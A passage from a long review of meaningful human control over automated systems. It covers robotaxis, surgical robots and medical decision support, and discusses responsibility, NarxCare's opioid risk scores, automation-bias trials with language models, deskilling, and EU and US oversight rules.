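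- **Learning communities.** Manufacturers, regulators and researchers would share what they learn about a particular use, such as trucking or public transport.

Driver assessment doesn't help when a car has no driver. Dynamic certification is more promising. An independent test of Waymo's software fix before its cars returned to the freeway in July might have caught the problem, if the test had included enough varied construction zones. Developing such tests is difficult, and the workshop's experts acknowledged that it needs a lot of basic research.

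In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) want governments to go further and require manufacturers, as well as those who build roads and digital infrastructure, to have an enforceable action plan for meaningful human control. They also want designers to add a safety buffer, such as extra time for a handover or a request for confirmation, wherever the software's version of a human reason might be wrong. Such a buffer might have kept the car in Austin behind the bus.

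They draw some of this from driverless metros, which have run since the 1980s with no known major accident caused mainly by the automation. Metro operators keep people and other traffic off the tracks, put doors between the platform and the train, and monitor operations continuously from a control room. Robotaxi companies cannot clear city streets of people and other traffic, and Waymo has chosen not to monitor its cars continuously. The metros' record therefore supports restricting where automated cars drive more than it supports expecting the same safety on open streets.

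### If everyone has some control, does anyone?

When control is spread over this many people, each can say that another was responsible. In Austin, the agent only answered a question, the software made the decision, the designers had arranged for humans to advise it, and the state had let the company operate. It can therefore seem that nobody controlled the car.

Calvert, Johnsen and George reply that meaningful human control belongs to the whole system, including its people, vehicles, roads and control centres. It can be shared rather than held by one person, as it is when an airline pilot relies on mechanics.

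This works well for tracking, since a system can respond to human reasons that reach it by many routes. It is not enough for tracing, which still needs a single person with both the understanding and the responsibility.

One way to repair the reply is to adopt Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' requirement that people know they are responsible when they make a morally significant decision. Control can be shared as long as someone is responsible for each important decision. For a robotaxi, that means somebody is responsible for the decision to return to the freeway, somebody for what the car does after a "No", and somebody for how many agents are on duty. One person should also be responsible for how these decisions fit together, because a combination of choices that may each have looked reasonable led the car in Austin to pass the bus.

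Waymo may well have such people. It records every interaction between agents and cars, and an outside auditor reviewed its remote assistance programme in 2025. But it treats its operating procedures and detailed incident logs as trade secrets, so the public cannot check whether it does. A regulator could require the list of owners, in confidence, as a condition of the permit.

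## Control in medicine: clinicians, patients and institutions

A hospital already has much of what a robotaxi company would need to set up. It has procedures for making decisions, rules on who is liable for them, bodies that deal with harm to patients, and a code of medical ethics. Hille and colleagues argue that these set a minimum for control over AI, because they give doctors, patients and relatives rights that new software should not take away.

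It is hard to say who controls a medical decision. A specialist, a ward doctor, a nurse and the patient's family may all contribute to it, and none of them can be sure how the treatment will turn out. A good decision also depends partly on the patient's values. Suppose software recommends removing a singer's larynx because surgery offers a slightly better chance of survival than radiotherapy. Even if the odds are correct, the recommendation is wrong for her if she would accept the extra risk to keep her voice. Her wish should normally settle the matter, whereas a car passenger's wish to arrive on time is only one consideration among many. A very accurate system can therefore fail the tracking condition if the patient's wishes cannot change the treatment.

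### What medical writers mean by control

Most of the medical literature does not specify who exercises meaningful human control, when, or for what purpose. Hille and colleagues found 168 passages on meaningful human control in the 42 records they reviewed, and coded each passage for nine features, including these three. For every feature, most passages specified nothing; 124 gave no purpose and 146 did not clearly indicate timing. Only 8 of the records mention the tracking and tracing conditions, although those that discuss conditions for control agree that these two are central. Some records that cite tracing do not explain that it requires somebody to understand the system.

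The search required the exact phrase "meaningful human control", so it missed work on doctors' authority or human oversight that used other terms. The figures show how loosely people used the phrase up to 2021, but they don't measure how much people had thought about control in medicine.

To bring some order to this, Hille and colleagues divide control into three activities:

- **Enabling control** means putting the conditions for it in place. Authors mostly gave this job to designers (19 mentions), followed by legislators (6) and researchers (4).
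- **Exercising control** means steering or monitoring the system in use. Authors mostly gave this to clinicians (25 mentions), with patients (5) and designers (4) far behind.
- **Evaluating control** means checking whether anyone really had it. Hardly any passages named someone to do this, and government authorities came up only twice.

When night-shift doctors use software that scores a patient's risk, the developer enables control by reporting where the score is unreliable, and the hospital by giving doctors time to examine the patient. The doctor exercises control, ideally together with the patient. Somebody else should later evaluate that control by checking whether doctors ever depart from the score when they have reason to. The literature has largely neglected this check. If doctors never depart from the score in such cases, the hospital may have to enable control better by changing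 its staffing or the way the software presents the score.

Hille and colleagues also warn against treating "meaningful human control" as a label that makes a system acceptable. A system can be under human control and still be irresponsible to use, as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a commander who controls an unlawful weapon.

The review also suggests that clinicians may have a duty to make sure there is control in the first place. Clinicians are usually thought to be responsible for an outcome only if they had control. Under this duty, however, a doctor who relies on software she cannot judge might be at fault for using it, even though she had too little control to be responsible for its particular mistake. This seems reasonable for a senior doctor who helped to choose the software, but harsh on a junior doctor who found it already installed.

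### Decision support and the authority to disagree

Two of the review's three authors had earlier helped to write a proposal for controlling clinical decision support. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, find three requirements in it:

- The law ensures that a human is in the loop and can be held accountable.
- People have a say over who uses their data and for what purpose.
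- Clinicians decide when to defer to the software and when to act on their own judgement.

How much this requires of a clinician depends on the software. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, report that the same proposal distinguishes three kinds of system. A conventional system takes patient data and gives the doctor a statement to consider. An integrative system gathers the data itself and writes to the patient's health record. A fully automated system changes who has the authority to decide. Integrative systems deserve particular attention because the next doctor may read a score in the record as an established fact about the patient.

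Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that the proposal is too general to show whether a clinician is in control in a particular case. That is true, but its requirement that patients be co-managers of their data covers something that tracking and tracing can miss. A hospital might respect all of a patient's wishes about her treatment while giving her no say over whether a company trains software on her scans.

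### How a surgeon's control changes with the robot

Surgical robots allow a more exact account, because they divide the physical work with the surgeon in different ways. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, use a scale that runs from 0, no autonomy, to 5, full autonomy. They discuss only the first four levels, since they thought the top two too remote at the time:

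| Level | What the robot does | Example | What the surgeon needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies her hand movements, scaling them down and removing tremor | The da Vinci system for keyhole surgery | To see whether the result matches her intentions |
| 1 | Guides her instruments or keeps them out of certain areas | RIO, for precise bone cutting | Time and information to override it |
| 2 | Carries out a task she has chosen | ROBODOC, which prepares the thigh bone for a hip implant | To watch without touching, and step in promptly |
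| 3 | Proposes how to carry out the task | CyberKnife, which plans radiation treatment | To understand the plan and judge it in time |

At level 0, the robot's corrections bring its movements closer to what the surgeon intends. From level 1 upwards, the robot may work against her intentions, for example by resisting when she moves an instrument towards an area it treats as forbidden. She knows where that area is if she marked it out herself, but she has to check it more often if the robot worked it out from earlier operations.

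Two robots at the same level can therefore need very different supervision. ROBODOC works on bone, which is rigid and easy to measure. STAR, an experimental robot, stitched an anaesthetised pig's intestine, a soft tissue that shifts with breathing and blood flow. It stitched better than expert surgeons on several measures. But a surgeon supervising STAR has to judge whether it is adapting properly to unpredicted movements, which takes more attention than watching ROBODOC.

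Ficuciello and colleagues see a conflict between control and the patient's good in microsurgery, where surgeons join tiny blood vessels and nerves. Few surgeons can do this, so a robot that did the joining could let less experienced surgeons treat many more patients. But perhaps only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong. If the hospital requires expert supervision, it loses much of the benefit. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could prepare less experienced surgeons to supervise the robot, but do not answer.

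The conflict is sharper in emergencies. If an aneurysm bleeds heavily, a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. The surgeon might then have only a few moments to veto the plan, or no say at all. Ficuciello and colleagues describe this as possibly giving up meaningful human control for the patient's benefit. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (2024), Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini still see possible tensions of this kind in emergency surgery and microsurgery.

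On the Delft account, the surgeon could keep control without approving the plan. She and the hospital could decide beforehand which kinds of bleeding the robot may treat and when it must stop. Pilots similarly rely on an automatic system to avoid a collision. Somebody must still understand the robot well enough to set those limits.

### When is it fair to hold the doctor responsible?

Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a surgeon may be responsible for harm caused by a robot if she neglected these supervision duties and could have prevented it by performing them. If she performed them carefully, she can rebut the accusation, and responsibility may pass to someone else. This protects her only if a surgeon can actually perform the duties.

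Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, apply a similar limit to the law. They argue that it is wrong to hold an individual responsible where this would be unfair, especially if she doesn't fully understand how the machine reached its suggestion or how good its training data were. But they also think that people may need to be responsible, and feel responsible, for medicine to keep up its standards. They propose arranging decisions so that it becomes acceptable to hold the human in the loop responsible. A hospital would have to give the doctor enough control before making her the responsible person.

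Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, also keep responsibility with people, because they think only humans have the autonomy and sentience that moral agency requires. They analyse doctors' responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence, which is the care that others can reasonably expect. A court can examine whether a doctor exercised due diligence even when nobody could have predicted the software's mistake.

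### An argument from the purpose of medicine

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for clinicians' authority. It builds on Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality. In their view, medicine's purpose is the good of the sick person, and doctors' duties follow from that purpose, not only from the law. Doctors take on these duties when they publicly commit to using their skills for patients.

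Pellegrino thought a doctor had to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help to find a diagnosis and list the treatments. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that deciding what should be done still takes a person who can bear three responsibilities:

- **Epistemic:** justifying how general knowledge applies to this individual.
- **Relational:** responding to the patient as someone who is suffering.
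- **Phronetic**, from the Greek word for practical wisdom: judging what is right in this case, including when to set a protocol aside.

They conclude that AI can bear none of these, and that institutions must therefore protect the clinician's room to exercise them. They propose five requirements:

1. Clinicians can override the software when its advice conflicts with the patient's values, the circumstances or their own assessment.
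2. Nobody forces clinicians to follow the software, and departing from its advice is as easy as accepting it.
3. Clinicians can find out enough about how the software works to recognise when it doesn't suit a patient.
4. Patients know when AI contributes to their care, what it is for and what its limits are.
5. Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use.

The second requirement is the easiest to test. Image-reading software fails it if a radiologist can accept a finding with one click but must write a justification to reject it. She can still disagree, but on a busy day agreeing takes much less effort. Omeljančiuk and colleagues think EU law on human oversight does too little about such pressures, because it mainly covers whether a system is safe to operate, not whether its use is right for a particular patient.

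Their argument gives good grounds for having a person answer to the patient, but it does not show that the doctor's judgement is better whenever she and the software disagree. They accept that doctors should consult a tool if there is evidence that it reduces errors, but they distinguish this from a duty to defer to it.

The fifth requirement also limits what patients can control. A patient may refuse a treatment, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues do not think informed consent should let her restrict the tools a doctor uses to provide safe care. This is reasonable for a laboratory test, where she has little reason to care which machine the hospital uses, but harder to accept when the tool uses her personal history to judge whether she can be trusted. If patients have a say over how others use their data, as the earlier proposal on decision support recommends, they should have some say over this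 use too.

### Patients as fellow workers

Salloch and Eriksen give patients a larger role. They follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who took from Kant the idea that people who reason together are "fellow workers" who have to listen to each other and be open to challenge. In shared decision-making, the usual ideal in medicine, the doctor explains the evidence and the patient explains what she prefers. Salloch and Eriksen think the patient should also help interpret the software's output.

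A patient doesn't need medical training to question her risk score. She can ask why it is high, or whether it accounts for the operation she had last year. To answer, the doctor has to think about her case rather than just repeat the score. Salloch and Eriksen hope that this will reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. They cite research showing that people reason more carefully when they know they must give reasons but don't know which kinds of reasons others will expect.

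Salloch and Eriksen acknowledge that making users more accountable, or telling them about automation bias, has done little to reduce it. A patient's questions might work better because they concern the case at hand and need an immediate answer. They do not test this directly, so it remains a plausible suggestion.

Patients can also help designers. In a study of a tool for discussing medical evidence with patients, one clinician doubted that patients could grasp the concept of "uncertainty". Salloch and Eriksen point out that this is a factual claim, which the designers could check by talking to patients. They also argue that what counts as a good explanation depends on who needs it. A patient may not want to know how each variable affected her result, but she may find it helpful to know that experts labelled the training data, or that the designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer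 cases.

One objection is that this expects too much of people who are ill, frightened or unable to decide for themselves. Salloch and Eriksen reply that doctors should adapt the ideal to the patient and the situation. Another objection is that it makes patients responsible for the software's mistakes. Salloch and Eriksen reply that patients should be answerable but not accountable. A patient is answerable if others can discuss reasons with her and expect a response, but she is accountable only if she faces sanctions when the decision goes wrong.

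This partnership depends on the doctor taking the patient's contribution seriously. Software can make that less likely.

### NarxCare: a score that discredits the patient

NarxCare, a system used in the United States, scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score with the patient's records, and doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe an opioid.

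The full list of factors behind the score is not public. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, who reports that the factors include a criminal record, past sexual assault, and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey might mean that someone is visiting many doctors to collect prescriptions, but people in rural areas often have to travel far for care. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had a cancer diagnosis, which explained why they needed more care.

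In another case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a condition that can cause severe pain, because she had a high score. It gave her no chance to explain. Her record later turned out to include her pet's medication, which had affected the score.

Officially, NarxCare's score is only advisory, and the doctor decides. But Oliva points out that doctors who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and even the loss of their licence. In another study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Some of the pressure to follow the score comes from the law and doctors' fear of prosecution, so redesigning the software or improving training would not be enough to give them back their control.

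Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe what happens to these patients as epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. It has two main forms:

- **Testimonial injustice** occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than they deserve. For example, a doctor might discount a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate.
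- **Hermeneutical injustice** occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. Women with postpartum depression faced this before doctors recognised the condition.

With NarxCare, the problem is mainly testimonial. A patient knows why she travelled so far or how much pain she is in, but the high score makes her look like someone who would lie about it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three constraints that can keep her knowledge out of the decision:

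- **The objectification constraint.** Staff treat the patient as a source of data rather than someone who can tell them things. They read her record and score but do not ask about her pain.
- **The capacity constraint.** After repeated dismissals, the patient loses confidence in her own knowledge and becomes less able to take part.
- **The self-silencing constraint.** The patient could still explain her situation, but she chooses not to because she expects nobody to take it seriously. She confirms her symptoms and leaves out the rest.

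The evidence is strongest for objectification, which fits the case of the woman with endometriosis. Researchers have also found that clinicians who see a worrying score often end the conversation or do not tell the patient about the score. These findings make the other two constraints plausible, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly infer them from work on other kinds of injustice. They do not show how often NarxCare itself causes patients to lose confidence or keep quiet.

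Doctors can suffer epistemic injustice too. Their expertise ought to affect the decision, but the threat of legal punishment discourages them from using it. Following the score is safer for them, so the threat discourages them from taking responsibility when it should do the opposite.

### Is justice part of control, or a separate value?

One could say that NarxCare is under human control but treats people unfairly. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio reject this division. Their argument concerns tracking, not tracing, and has four steps:

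1. Meaningful human control requires a system to track people's reasons, and in medicine those people include patients and clinicians.
2. It can respond only to reasons that reach it.
3. Epistemic injustice keeps some of those reasons from reaching it.
4. Reducing epistemic injustice is therefore necessary for control, not just desirable for its own sake.

The "what if" test for tracking supports them. Suppose a doctor distrusts a patient because of his score and refuses him an opioid that he happens not to need. The decision is right, but she would also have refused him if he had been in severe pain that only he could report. The system of doctor and software therefore does not track his reasons.

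The argument applies only where patients or clinicians know something that would otherwise be missing. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that patients' testimony may matter less in radiology, where the relevant information is largely in the image. Tracking can also fail without prejudice. In the case of the pet's medication, the failure began with an error in the record, and the injustice came when the hospital gave the woman no chance to correct it.

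Justice also matters apart from its effect on control. Suppose a doctor dismisses a patient's account of her pain, but a scan then reveals the cause and she gets the right treatment. Through the scan, the system has responded to her reason for seeking care, so tracking may succeed, but the doctor has still wronged her by not believing her. A hospital that valued listening to patients only as a way to improve control would have no reason to regret this.

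A harder problem is deciding whose reasons are relevant. NarxCare may respond quite well to the authorities' aim of reducing opioid prescriptions. According to Oliva, a fall in prescriptions is treated as a success even if patients who lose their medication become seriously ill or turn to illegal drugs. If only the authorities' reasons mattered, the system might satisfy the tracking condition. We can conclude that it fails only if we first decide that the patients' reasons count too, which is a judgement about justice.

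Pozzi and Santoni de Sio make a related point when they warn that, under epistemic injustice, people may mistake dominant reasons for relevant ones. Justice therefore enters the account even earlier than their four steps suggest, so their argument will not persuade someone who denies that patients' reasons should count. Such a person could agree that patients have lost control but say they were never meant to have it.

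Epistemic justice requires a doctor to give each patient the credibility he deserves, without requiring her to believe everything he says. Some people mislead doctors to obtain opioids, and a doctor who ignored this could cause serious harm. A score based on travel distance cannot by itself establish how credible a patient is, so the doctor needs time to ask him about the distance and the freedom to act on a convincing answer.

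Inviting patients to help design the software would not be enough either. Patients who expect to be ignored may say little, and designers may restate what they do say in technical terms that leave out what the patients meant. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want patients and clinicians to have real power over how developers design such systems and how hospitals introduce them, but leave concrete proposals to future research.

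The case suggests that a hospital could start by showing patients their scores, letting them dispute the data, and correcting mistakes before a doctor relies on the scores. It could also ask doctors to record briefly why they followed or rejected a high score, so that neither choice took more effort. But a hospital cannot protect a doctor from prosecution or from losing her licence. Legislators and licensing boards would have to make clear that prescribing against the score, for good medical reasons, is not misconduct.

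## Whether a clinician who reviews AI advice is in control

Protecting a doctor who overrides a score helps only if she can tell when to override it, and with decision support she normally has to judge that herself.

A clinician who reviews the software's advice has control only if she notices when a recommendation is wrong, has grounds for rejecting it, and is free to do so. The "what if" test for tracking covers all three conditions, because she passes it only if she would have done something else had the advice been wrong for this patient. Her record can't show this if the advice was always good, so researchers have to give doctors bad advice and see how they respond.

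### Noticing that the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments that predate today's AI models. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

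More recent trials use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran one in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

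In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the group given errors and 90.5% in the other group.

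Every participant had the training, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, only that it was not enough. The advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than a doctor would normally meet. That makes the total harm unrealistic, but it should have made the errors easier to suspect. A doctor whose software is wrong once a month has less reason to be on her guard, much like the Tesla drivers who relaxed on the motorway.

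AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The set included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 with false alarms. On the cases with a missed cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these cases less often and for less time, so they had searched less rather than been persuaded to drop a diagnosis.

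We can't infer much about ordinary screening from the size of that drop, because the study had ten readers and a test set full of errors. In a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. But a reader can find more cancers overall and still be worse at catching the ones the software misses, which is what her review is supposed to do.

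Warnings can help physicians who review AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

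The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models. This is a sensible way to direct a busy doctor's attention, but it means that she noticed more because their ratings showed her where to look. If all the models miss the same error, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

### Having grounds to reject it

Doctors do change their decisions after seeing AI advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Only 12% chose the right first step, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. After they saw advice from GPT-4, their average score over four questions rose by 18 percentage points.

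With GPT-4's advice, the physicians made better decisions about a hypothetical patient, but this doesn't show that they were in control. Goh and colleagues did not test how physicians responded to wrong advice, and physicians who followed whatever GPT-4 recommended would have improved too.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

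The revealing cases are the 48 in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
| At least one supports it | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |

Physicians nearly always rejected a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it. When one did, they gave up their own correct answer about two times out of three. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Trusting a supported answer is therefore a good rule on average, which makes the exceptions hard to catch. A textbook passage can also support an answer in general without fitting the patient in the question.

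The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. CORA's better-supported mistakes may also have been more plausible, in which case some physicians would have accepted them even without citations.

Sánchez suggests that how well a doctor reviews advice depends mainly on how easily she can check it. If software draws a box around a possible growth, she can look inside the box, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one herself. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but it fits the results fairly well. If it is right, review is also weakest when the doctor doesn't already know the answer, which is when language models are most useful.

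### How wording left people room to judge

The form of the advice matters as well as its content. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

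The researchers varied the man's identity at random, so the same summary might describe a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another. Some summaries also mentioned that he was Muslim. They divided the participants into five groups. One group had no AI advice. The other four had advice that was either biased or unbiased, in one of two styles:

- **Prescriptive:** the software told the participant to call for police help or for medical help.
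- **Descriptive:** the software flagged the call for risk of violence, or showed no flag.

The team produced the biased advice by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences until it suggested police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants did not know that the advice might be biased.

Neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men differently by race or religion without AI, but both groups did when given biased prescriptive advice. Medical experience did not noticeably reduce this effect. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the figures were 1.55 and 1.72.

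With biased flags, the disparities disappeared. The same model, with the same prejudice, no longer changed whom participants sent the police to.

Adam's explanation, in MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, is that being told what to do leaves little room for doubt, while a description leaves people to interpret the situation themselves. In the experiment, a participant who reads "call the police" can only accept or overrule that decision, while one who sees a flag for "risk of violence" still has to decide whom to send. To do that, she has to go back to the summary, where she may find nothing violent.

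The adherence figures support this reading. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect on those odds (the estimated odds ratio was 0.87, where 1 means no effect).

Descriptive wording weakened good advice as well as bad, so a hospital that adopts it gives up some of the benefit of a good model. When the advice was unbiased, a recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Non-experts hardly responded to unbiased flags. Clinicians responded to the unbiased flags but not to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues think the clinicians may have found it unreasonable that the biased model flagged so many calls.

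The evidence that flags remove bias is also weaker for clinicians than it appears from the main result. With biased flags, the plausible range for the effect of race on their decisions was 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with prescriptive advice. Because the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, participants may also have guarded against prejudices that a name or an accent would have triggered.

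The wording of an AI flag protects a clinician's judgement only while the flag remains a description. NarxCare's score is also formally a description, but doctors who fear losing their licence can read it as an instruction.

### Being free to disagree

Fear of a lawsuit can have the same effect without any regulator. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed.

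A radiologist has more to lose by dismissing an AI flag than by following it. She is neither sued nor thanked for dismissing a false alarm, but if she dismisses a correct flag, the software's record becomes evidence against her. If she and the software both miss a bleed, her mistake is somewhat easier to defend. She will therefore tend to follow flags even when her own judgement is better, and ordering another scan will often seem the safest choice.

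How a hospital arranges the work can change this. In a follow-up study that Penn State reported in March 2026, mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Jurors apparently want the radiologist to have examined the scan carefully herself. A second reading takes time, though, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. In the eye-tracking study, even a single careful review took readers 34 seconds for cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for cases with none.

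Few such cases have reached real courts so far. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that the software made it. This would help a doctor who disagreed with the software after careful thought more than one who had no time to form a reason.

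### Whether routine use wears away the skill

A clinician needs her own skill to notice what the software misses, and she may lose that skill by relying on the software. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because this was a simple before-and-after comparison, a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

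*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

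| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start, so using it had neither improved nor worsened their own ability to find polyps. However, three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the count left out the smallest polyps, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

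The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss in performance may fade once doctors stop using the software.

That is reassuring for a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month, but not for one that relies on doctors to review the system's output. Those doctors are still using AI, so their position is closer to that of the Polish doctors, whose unaided performance is roughly what a patient depends on when the software flags nothing.

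Trainees may face a different problem, since they could start to rely on AI before they have developed their own skills. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling" in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, and acknowledge that the evidence for it is still mostly conceptual. They propose that doctors form their own view before they see the AI's, and that medical schools reserve some exercises for work without AI. Both proposals are plausible but have not been properly tested.

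### What the rules ask of review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. Xu and colleagues explain that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the organisations that use them must assign competent people with the authority and resources to do so. Under the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system.

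These duties do not yet apply to medical systems. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk uses, which include emergency triage systems, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules may not cover a doctor who consults a general-purpose chatbot, depending on what the provider intends the chatbot for.

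Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the professionals must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance in January 2026. It now generally does not apply its device rules to software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

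Neither regime requires anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice. The American test is whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation. Chanda's physicians could see the basis, and it often led them to give up a correct answer. As Sánchez notes, a hospital can satisfy a demand for a human in the loop by having somebody countersign recommendations without examining them.

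AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, comes closer. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* states that "clinician checks output" is not enough, and describes four loops in which people need to be involved:

- **Design:** clinicians and patients help to develop the tool.
- **Clinical:** somebody receives the output and accepts, changes or overrides it.
- **Governance:** somebody decides which tools to use, where, and on what evidence.
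- **Learning:** somebody monitors the tool after its introduction and answers for updates.

The last two deal with failures that no individual doctor could notice. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, error rates that a doctor who sees one alert at a time could not work out.

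AMIA wants clinical validation and continuous monitoring, and asks policymakers to fund tests of how people and AI work together, but its proposals set no standard for how often a reviewer should catch a mistake. It also treats software as lower-risk if a clinician reviews its advice before it affects the patient, which assumes that the review works.

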